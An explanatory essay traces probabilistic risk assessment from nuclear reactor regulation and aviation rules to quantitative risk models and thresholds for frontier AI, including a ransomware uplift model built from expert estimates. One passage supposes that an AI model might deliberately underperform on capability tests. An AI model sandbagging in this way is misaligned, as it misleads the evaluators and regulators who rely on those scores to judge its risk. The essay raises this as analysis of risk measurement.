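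Even *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, a defence of the study by Science Applications, Inc., concluded that the error range was too narrow by a factor of 13 and that the average risk figure was probably 12 times too high.

In January 1979, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary. Two months later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and coolant escaped. The operators thought the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The containment held, and little radioactive material reached the public.

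Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks and operator errors as important causes of meltdowns. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC was not giving these dangers enough priority in its research and regulation. After the accident, official inquiries called for more risk assessment, and the NRC began using it again.

If the toy plant's operators misread one in every hundred small leaks and switch off both pumps, the core damage frequency rises from about 1 in 90,000 to about 1 in 9,000 per year, even though the equipment is as reliable as before. Better operator training would therefore do more for safety at this plant than a third pump.

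The accident supported the study's ranking of the dangers, though one accident could not confirm that meltdowns happen once in 20,000 reactor-years. A regulator needs the ranking to decide where to look first.

### The safety goals and NUREG-1150

In 1986, the NRC stated how much risk it would accept from a nuclear plant. For an average person living within a mile, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 per cent of the risk from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1 per cent of the cancer risk from all other causes. Smith and colleagues put these limits at 1 in 2 million and 1 in 500,000 per year, respectively.

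An analyst needs all three levels of a PRA to check these goals, so the NRC also uses a simpler benchmark, a core damage frequency of no more than 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. The toy plant easily meets this benchmark until the analysis includes the operators' mistakes, and then it fails. The NRC treats these figures as goals, so a plant does not lose its licence merely because an estimate exceeds one. The health goals count only deaths, so they leave out the harm of a long evacuation.

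In 1990 the NRC published NUREG-1150, a successor to WASH-1400 that covered five plants. The analysts took much more care to carry the uncertainty in each input through to the result. At Surry in Virginia, the estimated risk of early death for a person living nearby was about 1 in 50 million per year, 25 times lower than the goal. At Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, it was about 1 in 20 billion. Rasmussen later observed that the new estimates of core melt frequency agreed closely with his own and that the uncertainty ranges overlapped. The agreement is reassuring but weaker evidence than it looks, because both groups used similar methods and could have overlooked the same accidents.

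A figure as low as 1 in 20 billion is also a reason for doubt. Apostolakis writes that experienced analysts become more suspicious as reported probabilities get lower. He considers the main accident scenarios and the uncertainties to be the valuable results of a PRA, and he thinks nobody should act on one that independent experts have not reviewed.

### Objections and replies

The oldest objection is that no analyst can list every accident. An accident missing from the tree adds nothing to the total, so each omission makes the plant look safer than it is. Lewis and colleagues agreed that a complete tree is impossible, but disagreed about how much the missing accidents might matter. They noted that in three years nobody had found a new sequence that would double the study's estimate of the risk. Some members concluded that missing accidents would at most multiply that estimate by a small factor,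 while others had "a nagging uncertainty that something will turn up". One member, the physicist Frank von Hippel, questioned whether anyone could be so confident about a system as complex as a reactor.

Apostolakis replies that a PRA covers thousands of scenarios with multiple failures, far more than any traditional analysis. This is a good reason to do a PRA but not to give up safety margins, which offer some protection even against accidents that nobody has listed. Smith and colleagues describe a partial remedy, in which the analyst leaves part of the permitted risk unused to allow for unknown scenarios, though somebody still has to guess how much to leave.

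Common causes raise a similar problem. In 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to check for air leaks and started a fire that burned through cables serving several safety systems. The single-failure rule leaves out most such events. A PRA includes them, but its estimate depends heavily on an assumption about how often they happen. If only a hundredth of the toy plant's train failures had a shared cause, instead of a tenth, the core damage frequency from small leaks would be about 1 in 500,000 rather than 1 in 90,000. Small leaks would be the main danger in either case, so the ranking of dangers is more trustworthy than the total.

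Human error is harder to include. Apostolakis concedes that analysts do not account well for the mistakes that make an accident worse, such as those at Three Mile Island. They leave out a plant's safety culture (how seriously its staff and managers take safety), and he thinks they may never be able to include it. He also doubts the models that assign failure rates to software, and prefers extensive testing and a mix of different programs.

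When a newspaper complained that risk studies omit "one technician's unbelievable stupidity", he answered that they also omit acts of unbelievable intelligence. At Browns Ferry, for instance, the operators improvised a way to keep the core cool after the fire disabled much of their equipment. The two omissions bias the risk estimate in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

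Another objection is that there is too little data. Analysts often have to rely on expert opinion, which Lewis and colleagues defended by pointing to horse racing, where the final odds closely match the results over time. The comparison works for pumps and valves, which engineers have often seen fail, but not for a burst reactor vessel, which no expert has experienced. Lewis and colleagues wanted extra caution in such cases, and where data were limited they preferred an upper and a lower bound to a single number.

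Apostolakis adds that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone does a PRA, and that someone has to decide anyway. He is right, provided the analyst reports the uncertainty honestly. A precise-looking number can mislead people more than an admission of ignorance, as WASH-1400's executive summary shows.

The reply is weakest for sabotage, which the NRC's safety goals leave out. Smith and colleagues explain that the likelihood of an attack can change with current events, and that attackers adapt when a plant improves its defences. An analyst can still assume that an attack has happened and use an event tree to see whether the plant would survive. Smith and colleagues also discuss a method that ranks attacks by their difficulty and consequences, which avoids estimating their frequency. Because neither method estimates the probability of an attack, neither can give a figure for the total risk.

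### Predictions and the historical record

One test is to compare the predicted frequencies with what has happened. In 2011, Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, counted 11 reactors with serious core damage in about 14,400 reactor-years of commercial operation worldwide, or about 1 in 1,300 reactor-years. Typical PRA predictions are between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50,000. At 1 in 20,000, one would expect fewer than one damaged core over the whole period.

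The gap is much too large to be bad luck, but it does not show that the PRAs were wrong by the same factor. Cochran's count includes early experimental designs and the Soviet reactor at Chernobyl, which differ greatly from the plants most of the predictions describe. In five of the 11 cases, the damage was light enough for the operators to repair the reactor and restart it. Three of the others were at Fukushima, where a single tsunami caused all three meltdowns, so they are not independent evidence. The record does show that the average reactor of the past was less safe than modern reactors are predicted to be.

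American water-cooled reactors are a fairer comparison for WASH-1400. They have run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years with one meltdown, at Three Mile Island. If Rasmussen's estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year is right, the chance of at least one meltdown in that time was about 22 per cent, so the record is compatible with his estimate. It is also compatible with rates from 1 in 900 to 1 in 200,000, a range that runs from unacceptable to excellent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, the industry would need about 300,000 reactor-years without a meltdown, which would take the world's 440 or so reactors nearly 700 years.

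Where failures are more common, the record of actual failures is a better test of the estimates. Apostolakis cites an early PRA of the space shuttle that put the chance of losing the vehicle between 1 in 230 and 1 in 76 flights. When he wrote, NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights, or about 1 in 57. The estimate was somewhat too low but of the right order of magnitude, whereas some older studies had put the risk as low as 1 in 100,000. For nuclear plants, engineers can test parts of the calculation the same way, by counting how often pumps fail to start or small leaks occur. They can also look for near misses that the trees do not contain. Lewis and colleagues did this in 1978 and found only one possible example, the fire at Browns Ferry.

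## Probabilistic risk estimates for frontier AI

A nuclear regulator can compare a calculated core damage frequency with a benchmark of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. An AI developer can't make a similar comparison with a capability score alone. If a model solves 55 per cent of the tasks in a test of hacking skills, the score doesn't measure how much harm the model could cause or how likely that harm is. Touzet and colleagues therefore treat a capability score as an input to a risk model, which should produce an amount of harm and a probability.

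*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the intended output. If a model scores above a certain level on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), an analyst could be 90 per cent confident that the expected damage will exceed $1 billion a year. A regulator could compare this claim with a risk threshold, and events could prove it wrong. Almost no outcome could disprove a prediction that damage will rise "significantly", but if analysts predict a tenfold rise and damage stays flat, they have to revise their model.

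Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) object in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* that developers who rely on capability thresholds never measure the risk itself, so nobody can tell how much their safeguards reduce it or whether that is enough. Both papers, and the one by Touzet and colleagues, come mainly from SaferAI, a research organisation that campaigns for quantitative risk modelling.

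### Adapting PRA to AI systems

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) set out to adapt PRA to systems that nobody can take apart and test piece by piece. Such a system's behaviour can change with every release, and a capable system may fail in ways that no analyst included in the analysis. They compare the task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while it runs.

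Their method starts with the AI system rather than a list of well-known dangers. The assessor considers four kinds of "aspect": what the system can do, what specialist knowledge it has, what tools and access it has, and which parts of society it could affect. The assessor then looks for ways each aspect could lead to harm, alone or combined with others. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that incompetence counts as well as competence, because a system can do damage by failing at a task.

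The assessor then traces the risk pathways, the chains of events that connect an aspect to a harm. The assessor might work forwards, asking what could happen if a model that writes convincing emails also had access to a company's address book, or backwards from a regional blackout, asking which abilities an attacker would need from the model. These methods resemble the event trees and fault trees of a nuclear PRA, which stop at the plant boundary, but they also trace effects through society.

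To estimate how likely a pathway is, Wisakanto and colleagues suggest multiplying three probabilities, in a formula that Murray and colleagues quote:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(capability is misused, if it exists) × P(harm occurs, if it is misused)

Suppose there is a 1 in 2 chance that a model can help with a certain attack, a 1 in 100 chance that someone uses it that way in a given year, and a 1 in 10 chance that the attempt succeeds. Multiplying these gives the scenario a probability of 1 in 2,000 per year. If better monitoring made misuse ten times rarer, the figure would fall to 1 in 20,000, even though the model's score on a capability test would stay the same. The probability that the model can help is rarely 0, because a test may miss an ability.

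Since such events have no record, Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to choose likelihood bands that span orders of magnitude and to record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. A matrix combines the likelihood band with a severity band, which runs from marginal to globally catastrophic, to give one of ten risk levels. Bands reflect the uncertainty better than exact figures, but they can still be too wide to help a decision-maker much. If each of the three probabilities could lie anywhere within a tenfold band, their product could vary a thousandfold. The formula also suits misuse better than accidents, because its middle term concerns a misuser and an accident has none.

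### A model of ransomware attacks

SaferAI's cyber model breaks an attack into many more steps. Murray and colleagues modelled nine kinds of attack, from amateur email fraud to espionage by a leading state. For each, they estimated four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attacks each makes per year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage a successful attack causes.

In the scenario the researchers studied most closely, a gang of about ten people breaks into a company with 75 to 250 employees, steals its data, encrypts its files and demands a ransom. They divided the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of hackers' methods. They first estimated each step's chance of success for a gang with no useful help from AI.

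| Step | What the gang has to do | Chance of success without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Break in through a flaw in a public-facing web application | 60% |
| Execution | Run malicious code on the company's machines | 50% |
| Privilege escalation | Gain an administrator's powers | 70% |
| Lateral movement | Spread to other machines | 65% |
| Impact | Encrypt files and disable backups | 80% |
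| Four other steps combined | Find, collect and send out data while controlling the malware remotely | About 59% |

The gang has to complete every step, so the probabilities multiply to 6.4 per cent. The researchers assumed ten such gangs, 200 attacks per gang per year and about $0.8 million of damage per success:

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million per year

Most of the $0.8 million is the cost of recovery. The ransom adds about $165,000 on average, because they assumed that only 30 per cent of victims pay. As a check, they scaled the gangs' income up to the whole ransomware trade and got about $600 million a year, compared with a reported total of $813 million for 2024. The baseline is therefore at least plausible in size.

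### The experts and their disagreements

Estimating how AI changes these figures is harder. The researchers took tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a benchmark of real software flaws, and ranked them by difficulty. They then asked experts to estimate the chance that a particular step succeeds if the gang has full use of an AI model and a given task is the hardest that model can reliably solve.

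Nine of the 43 cybersecurity specialists invited took part. Each was asked for 50 estimates, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of difficulty. An estimate consisted of a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay within that range. The experts then discussed their reasoning in an online workshop led by experienced forecasters and estimated everything again.

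The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of gangs, than about the chance that a step would succeed, and this disagreement about quantities grew as the tasks got harder. Part of the reason may be that quantities, unlike probabilities, have no fixed upper limit. But the experts also disagreed about how crime works. Some expected AI to bring new gangs into the business. Others replied that technical skill was not the main barrier, pointing out that the ransomware group LockBit had demanded a deposit of one bitcoin from new partners. They were also divided on whether an AI model good at hacking would be any better at negotiating a ransom. The researchers had no benchmark for negotiation, so they tied that factor to Cybench, which they admitted was a poor fit.

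Some of the answers were questionable. One expert apparently overlooked the baseline without AI and gave a figure three times lower, and another gave the same estimate for every task. The researchers also tested whether experts gave wider ranges when their guesses were far from the group's average, as people who know they are outliers should. The correlation averaged 0.38, ranging from 0.08 for the least consistent expert to 0.8 for the most consistent.

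The nine specialists covered only the ransomware scenario. For the other eight, the researchers had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five imaginary experts, such as a malware analyst and a specialist in network defence, and one human expert reviewed the results. In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70 per cent lower. Because the factors are multiplied together, the increase in total risk based on the human estimates could be more than ten times the increase based on the simulated ones. The results for the other eight scenarios may be too low for the same reason, and there are no human estimates to check them against.

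### From estimates to a distribution

The researchers connect the factors in a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which quantities depend on which. The benchmark score is at the top. The chance that a step succeeds depends on that score and on whether the gang completed the previous step.

A Monte Carlo simulation then carries the experts' uncertainty through to the total. It picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from the range that expert gave, and multiplies the values. Using one expert at a time keeps related answers together, since someone who expects AI to attract more gangs may also expect each gang to do better. After many repetitions (100,000 for the simulated experts), the results form a distribution of possible annual damage.

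Based on the simulated experts' estimates, the most likely damage from the ransomware scenario was about $103 million a year with the best AI models of October 2025. The 5th percentile was $9 million and the 95th was $1.7 billion. With a model that could solve every task, the most likely damage rose to $196 million and the 95th percentile to $2.9 billion. The human experts were less certain than the simulated ones, especially about the more capable models, so these ranges are probably too narrow.

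### Which steps and safeguards matter

A developer can use such a risk model to compare safeguards, whereas a capability threshold shows only whether the AI model has crossed it. Suppose an AI model would raise the gang's chance of running its code from 50 to 75 per cent, and its chance of encrypting the files from 80 to 90 per cent. Taken separately, the first change would add about $51 million to the annual damage and the second about $13 million. A safeguard that withheld help with the first step would prevent about four times as much damage as one that withheld help with the second.

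Murray and colleagues made this comparison across all nine scenarios. They used Shapley values, which divide a joint result among its causes, to split the change in risk among the four factors. No factor dominated overall, as AI mainly increased the number of attackers in some scenarios and the chance of success or the damage in others. The number of attacks per gang was never the largest contributor, partly because a gang that attacks more often is more likely to attract the police.

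With the AI models of October 2025, the estimated risk was higher than the baseline in seven scenarios and lower in two, ransomware attacks on large companies and state espionage. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, but the researchers traced part of the decrease to a flaw in the method. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which lowered the average. The way a language model expresses uncertainty can therefore affect even the ranking of dangers, which is the more trustworthy part of a nuclear PRA.

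The risk model also leaves out the safeguards that developers control most directly. It assumes that criminals have full use of the AI model's abilities, because determined users could still get past the restrictions on even the best models. Once safeguards improve, Murray and colleagues would add the probability of getting past them as another factor. If AI raised the annual damage from $102 million to $200 million, and safeguards kept nine out of ten gangs from getting any help, the extra damage would fall from $98 million to about $10 million. Until someone estimates that factor, a developer cannot use the risk model to show that its restrictions are good enough.

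### Adaptive attackers, linked steps and missing data

Criminals adapt, as saboteurs at a nuclear plant would. The ransomware group Cl0p, for example, used to both steal and encrypt its victims' files, but now increasingly only steals them. Murray and colleagues therefore expect to keep revising and replacing their scenarios. They leave out any response by defenders because they assume attackers will probably adopt AI sooner. If that assumption is wrong, their estimates of AI's effect are too high.

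The steps of an attack also depend on each other, as the toy plant's two cooling trains did, because a skilled gang is more likely to succeed at every step. The researchers partly account for this by making each probability conditional on the previous step and on the AI model's score. Murray and colleagues also describe adding a shared cause, such as the attacker's skill, to the network, but they kept the cyber model simpler. For instance, it does not link the chance of success to the number of gangs, although easier attacks should attract more criminals.

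The most serious common cause may be the capability test. If testers fail to bring out what a model can do, or the model deliberately underperforms, every estimate that relies on the score will be too low. Murray and colleagues have not yet included this possibility, but they expect that it would outweigh every other source of uncertainty if they did.

The researchers have no accident record from which to calculate AI's contribution, so they start from crime statistics and case studies and ask experts to estimate the rest. To test their reviewing process, they altered three of the 12 probabilities in a baseline model, along with the reasons for them, and sent it to one of their reviewers, who objected to all three. The result suggests that a specialist can spot a bad estimate of ordinary crime, but one reviewer is a small sample, and nobody has comparable experience of crimes committed with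 future AI models. The researchers hope to publish predictions before trials that measure how much AI helps hackers, then compare those predictions with the results.

Even a good record might not contain the worst cases. Murray and colleagues warn that the experts' ranges for average damage probably underestimate the total if a few rare attacks cause most of the harm, and they recommend modelling such attacks separately.

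Analysts can keep risk estimates current as new AI models appear by linking risk to benchmark scores instead of to particular products. When a developer releases a model, an analyst can enter its score and get a new estimate without consulting the experts who made the original estimates. This works only while the benchmark still has tasks that AI models cannot solve. As models approach the maximum score, the analyst has to rely on the part of the scale where the experts' numerical estimates differed most.

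### The state of the field in 2026

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the use of established risk-analysis methods for frontier AI as still comparatively limited. The EU's code of practice nevertheless calls on its signatories to model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods. Jackson and colleagues, whose September 2026 paper drew on a workshop of 22 experts, report that the code does not define the term and that specialists do not agree on what it means. Their assessment comes from supporters of the approach, since several of them build such models, including the lead researchers on both SaferAI papers and the PRA adaptation.

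They compare SaferAI's method with one that Jackson and other colleagues proposed, which uses a larger Bayesian network to estimate whether the threat from AI-assisted attacks has crossed a risk threshold. That network includes defences, which the SaferAI model omits. But its arrows cannot form a loop, so it cannot directly represent attackers and defenders who keep reacting to each other. It also quickly becomes hard to fill in, because an event with ten yes-or-no causes needs a probability for each of their 1,024 combinations.

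Adding detail to any model makes the problem of dependence worse, because five factors have ten possible pairwise links and ten factors have 45. Jackson and colleagues say that most current models assume independence and that this assumption is rarely justified. Results are also hard to compare when two teams model the same danger with different structures.

Workshop participants wanted benchmarks designed for particular scenarios, so that experts would not have to extrapolate as far as they do from a cryptography puzzle to a ransom negotiation.

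The baseline may become harder to establish over time. SaferAI could start from crime statistics that mostly predate criminals' widespread use of AI. As AI becomes part of ordinary hacking, often without appearing in incident reports, Jackson and colleagues expect that researchers will no longer be able to tell reliably what crime would look like without it. Uplift trials with volunteers may then be the only way to measure AI's effect.

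## The combined view: fixed requirements checked against risk estimates

When the NRC returned to risk assessment after Three Mile Island, every American power reactor already had a licence under rules based on design-basis accidents. Risk studies had found gaps in those rules, such as a previously unnoticed way for high-pressure coolant to burst into weaker pipes outside the containment. The studies also found requirements that cost owners money but did little for safety. But the risk estimates also had gaps, so the NRC kept the old rules and used the estimates to check them.

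The NRC made this official in a 1995 policy statement, quoted in its *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018). Under the policy, the NRC would use PRA more widely, but in a way that "complements the NRC's deterministic approach" and supports defence in depth. Analysts were to make their estimates as realistic as practicable. The NRC could then relax needlessly strict requirements and propose new ones where the old ones were too weak. Owners still had to obey each existing rule until the NRC formally changed it.

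Officials call this "risk-informed" regulation. Shirley Jackson, then the NRC's chairman, explained the term in a 1997 speech that Smith and colleagues quote. Decision-makers consider risk figures along with defence in depth, good engineering practice and operating experience. A decision based on the figures alone would be "risk-based", which the NRC did not want.

### How much risk an owner may add

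The 2018 document, better known as Regulatory Guide 1.174, applies this policy to owners who want to change the terms of a plant's licence. An owner might want to test a valve less often, or keep the reactor running for longer while a pump is under repair. The change has to meet five conditions:

- It complies with current regulations, unless the owner openly asks for an exemption.
- It is consistent with defence in depth.
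- It keeps sufficient safety margins.
- Any increase in risk is small.
- The owner monitors the effects afterwards.

A PRA supplies the numbers for the fourth condition. Suppose the owner of the toy plant from the earlier sections wants to service cooling train A while the reactor is running. Normally, a small leak damages the core only if both trains fail, which happens about 1 time in 900. With train A out of service, the core depends on train B, which fails 1 time in 100. The added risk increases with the time spent on this work each year.

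| Train A out of service each year | Increase in core damage frequency | NRC limit that applies |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | About 1 in 1.4 million per year | Below 1 in 1 million: the NRC will consider the change, normally without a figure for the plant's total risk |
| 10 days | About 1 in 410,000 per year | Between 1 in 1 million and 1 in 100,000: the NRC will consider it only if the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000 |
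| 60 days | About 1 in 68,000 per year | Above 1 in 100,000: the NRC will not normally consider it |

The ten-day plan passes if the plant's total is 1 in 90,000, as the first calculation suggested. It fails if the analyst accounts for operators misreading small leaks, because the total is then about 1 in 9,000. The limits for large early releases of radioactive material work the same way and are ten times stricter.

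Even the three-day plan isn't approved automatically, because the other conditions still apply. With train A out of service, the plant does not meet the single-failure rule. The NRC allows such exceptions for short periods of testing and repair, but an owner who wants a new or longer one has to justify it. An owner also can't freely offset one risk against another. If a package of changes makes a fairly common accident more dangerous, better protection against a rare earthquake doesn't make up for it, even if the total risk falls.

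The NRC acknowledged that it could, in theory, have let owners drop any measure that was not needed to meet the legal minimum of safety and that either did little to reduce risk or was not worth its cost. It chose the stricter policy because the risk estimates were uncertain and because new safety problems kept appearing, even in a mature industry.

### Structuralists and rationalists

A rule that protects defence in depth regardless of risk estimates can also protect bad practices. The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards raised this problem in *The Role of Defense in Depth in a Risk-Informed Regulatory System* (1999), a letter to Jackson. The committee complained that "seemingly arbitrary appeals to defense in depth" had blocked or delayed sensible changes, such as new limits on leaks from steam generator tubes. In a paper attached to the letter, Sorensen, Apostolakis, Kress and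 Powers traced the dispute to two different ideas of what the layers of defence are for.

A "structuralist" decides which layers of protection a plant must have by repeatedly asking, "What if this barrier or safety feature fails?" This approach requires a containment building and an emergency plan, for instance, however unlikely anyone thinks a meltdown is. A "rationalist" begins with numerical limits, uses a PRA to show that the plant meets them, and adds layers to compensate for whatever the analysis leaves uncertain. On this view, a plant needs fewer extra layers when engineers understand it well.

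Suppose the designer of a new toy plant improves the cooling until the core melts only once in 200,000 years, and then proposes to leave out the containment. Even if every meltdown caused a large early release, such releases would happen half as often as the NRC's benchmark of 1 in 100,000 per year allows. A structuralist would reject the design immediately. A rationalist would ask how reliable the 200,000-year figure is, and might accept the design if it was reliable enough. The committee noted that a consistent rationalist could conceivably accept a reactor without containment.

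Sorensen and colleagues conceded that neither view includes a reliable way to tell when a plant has enough layers. In practice, they proposed being structuralist about the main lines of defence and rationalist about the details. A plant would have to meet one goal for preventing meltdowns and another for containing them. Below that level, risk estimates would determine how much protection to add, and fixed rules would cover whatever the estimates handled badly. Fire studies, for example, relied on subjective guesses about how many fires start near critical cables, so the committee suggested strict controls and regular inspections in those places. The committee also suggested smoke barriers, because the studies left out smoke damage.

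The committee also proposed a limit on uncertainty. A plant whose estimated risk was far below the risk limit could have a wide margin of error, while one close to it would need a narrower margin or another layer of protection. This would make the rationalist view much more precise, but only for uncertainty that a PRA can measure. The committee admitted that setting limits for other kinds of uncertainty would take considerable judgement. For a new technology, nearly all the uncertainty may be of these other kinds, in which case a rationalist has as much reason as a structuralist to insist on several layers of protection.

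Sorensen and colleagues expected the rationalist view to prevail eventually as risk models improved, but progress has been slow. In 1999, the committee complained that worries about defence in depth had delayed risk-informed criteria for changes that owners may make without asking the NRC first. A guide endorsing an alternative method for such changes took effect in June 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Issues New Risk-Informed Change Guide*.

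### Aircraft: extremely improbable and never from one fault

Aircraft designers have to meet both deterministic and probabilistic requirements. Under the US rule for aircraft wiring (Code of Federal Regulations, *System safety*), a catastrophic failure must be "extremely improbable" and must not result from a single failure. "Extremely improbable" means that nobody expects the failure to happen during the whole operational life of all aircraft of that type (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). According to *AC 25.1309-1*, an article on the official guidance, this means an average probability below one in a billion per flight hour.

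Suppose an engineer designs a single valve that would bring down the aircraft if it broke, and calculates that it will break once in ten billion hours. The valve easily meets the numerical limit, but the rule still forbids it. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need more than 300 years to complete a billion hours, so nobody could check the figure against experience. With two valves, each failing once in 100,000 hours, the calculated risk is the same, but engineers can measure the failure rates it depends on.

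It also depends on the valves failing independently. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, therefore counts a set of events as one failure if nobody can show that they are independent. For example, if ice in one pipe could block both valves, their failures would count as one.

Hidden faults also weaken the protection. If the second valve can break without anyone noticing, and mechanics check it only every 1,000 hours, it will be broken about 0.5 per cent of the time. The chance of losing both valves is then about 5 in 100 million per hour, or fifty times the limit. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) describes accidents and incidents that happened partly because the standards did too little about hidden faults. Its new rule limits the likelihood of a catastrophe from two failures when either could stay hidden for more than one flight.

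The combined test still depends on someone recognising which failures would be catastrophic. The test was already decades old when the Boeing 737 MAX crashes happened, and it did not prevent them.

### From a risk limit to a capability threshold

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes that AI companies combine risk thresholds with capability thresholds. It argues that risk thresholds are better in principle because they refer to the harm society cares about, whereas capability thresholds use a model's abilities as a stand-in. But testers can measure abilities much more reliably than anyone can estimate risk. The paper therefore recommends that a company use a risk threshold to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model.

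The company first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then builds a risk model to work out how capable the AI model could become before the risk exceeded that limit, and which safeguards would bring the risk back down.

The calculation can be short. All the numbers in this example are invented. A company decides that its model may cause at most one extra catastrophe per 1,000 years, and it believes that 20 groups a year try to cause one. The model may then raise each group's chance of success by at most:

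1/1,000 ÷ 20 = 5 in 100,000

If safeguards stop 90 per cent of the groups from getting any help, only two groups a year benefit from the model. The permitted rise is then ten times larger, at 5 in 10,000.

No trial could measure a rise of 5 in 100,000 directly, because about 20,000 volunteers would have to use the model to produce a single extra success. The company has to divide the attempt into steps and test those. Suppose there are five steps, and a group without the model has a 10 per cent chance of completing each, or 1 in 100,000 for all five. A rise of 5 in 100,000 brings the total to 6 in 100,000, which corresponds to a chance of about 14 per cent at each step. The company can then require that the model not raise success at a typical step from 10 per cent to more than 14 per cent, which is a capability threshold that a trial can test.

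| Attempts per year | Share stopped by safeguards | Permitted rise in success per attempt | Equivalent success rate at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | None | 5 in 100,000 | 14% |
| 20 | 90% | 5 in 10,000 | 22% |
| 20 | 99% | 5 in 1,000 | 35% |
| 200 | None | 5 in 1,000,000 | 11% |
| 200 | 90% | 5 in 100,000 | 14% |

The number of attempts is the least certain figure, because would-be attackers do not report themselves. If the true number is 200, the permitted rise is a tenth as large. An error of that size cancels out safeguards that stop 90 per cent of attempts, as the last row of the table shows. A smaller rise is also much harder to detect in testing. By the usual statistical standards, a trial needs about 1,000 people in each group to distinguish a success rate of 14 per cent from one of 10 per cent, and well over 10,000 in each to distinguish 11 per cent from 10.

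The choice of limit matters just as much. One catastrophe per 1,000 years is a very loose limit by the standards of other industries. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable frequency of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year. Even the loosest of those limits would permit a rise of only 5 in 100 million in the example, which no trial could distinguish from zero. A company that adopted such a limit would in effect have to show that its model gave attackers no help, or rely almost entirely on its safeguards.

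Someone also has to decide what the limit covers. If a single limit covers cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over AI, each can account for only part of the allowed risk. The US regulator of rocket launches once set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers, such as explosive debris, but later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million. Risks also add up across companies, so if ten AI companies each allow themselves one extra catastrophe per 1,000 years, the public could face one per century. Koessler and colleagues warn that a company might also use the recklessness it expects from its rivals to excuse its own.

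They don't want a company to follow such a calculation mechanically. A company might keep a capability threshold that looks too high given the estimate, if the capability has large benefits or the estimate seems unreliable. It could also compare a direct risk estimate with the risk threshold before a release, in case the capability threshold is wrong or out of date. If the estimate exceeds the risk threshold, the company might have to run more tests, or notify its board or a regulator, who could have the power to stop the release.

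### Pairing risk indicators with control indicators

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), by Siméon Campos of SaferAI and colleagues, makes safeguards part of the threshold. It uses a "key risk indicator", such as the model's score on a test, to measure how dangerous the model could be, and a "key control indicator" to measure how well the safeguards work. For each level of the risk indicator, the company states the level the control indicator must reach to keep the remaining risk within the company's limit. Ziosi and colleagues report that the proposal adapts established practices from nuclear power and aviation.

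The first three rows of the table can serve as such pairs. If the success rate at each step is no more than 14 per cent with the model's help, the company needs no safeguards to stay within the limit. At 22 per cent, its safeguards have to stop 90 per cent of attempts, and at 35 per cent they have to stop 99 per cent. A company that committed to these pairs would have to test its safeguards and publish a figure, whereas one that promised only "strong safeguards" could argue about whether it had kept its promise.

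That figure may be harder to obtain than the capability score. Testers can measure how often safeguards stop the attacks they have thought of, but real attackers may think of others. The attackers who get through are also unlikely to be typical. If safeguards stop the nine least skilled of ten groups, and the tenth was already the most likely to succeed, the safeguards reduce the danger by much less than 90 per cent. Touzet and colleagues say that risk models using both kinds of indicator still need development.

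### The EU code of practice

The EU has adopted a similar combination in its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), whose safety chapter came from working groups led by Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and others. Companies that sign the code can use it as evidence, though not conclusive proof, that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The safety chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable general-purpose models.

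Each company must write a framework that describes and justifies its "systemic risk acceptance criteria, including the systemic risk tiers". Tiers are levels of danger, and the company must state which safeguards it would need at each one. For every risk with tiers, it must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must state its assumptions.

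The company follows four steps before it puts a model on the market. First, it identifies the systemic risks. Second, it analyses each one, which includes testing the model, building a risk model and estimating the risk. The third step is "determining whether the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable". If they are not, the fourth step is to add safeguards and start again from the first. The tiers set a fixed line, which the company checks against the risk estimate.

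When the company compares a model with its criteria, it must add a safety margin. The margin must allow for the model becoming more capable after the assessment, for tests that failed to reveal everything it could do, and for users who get around the safeguards. The code does not specify the size of the margin. In the worked example, a company that feared its tests had missed half of the model's effect might halve the permitted rise, while another might reasonably divide it by ten.

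CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, notes that the tiers must be measurable and based on model capabilities, and that companies choose for themselves how much risk is acceptable. Because they must choose in advance, they cannot quietly relax the standard when a valuable model is ready for release. But a company could still choose a lax standard at the start, or revise its framework later and explain why. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set risk thresholds for AI.

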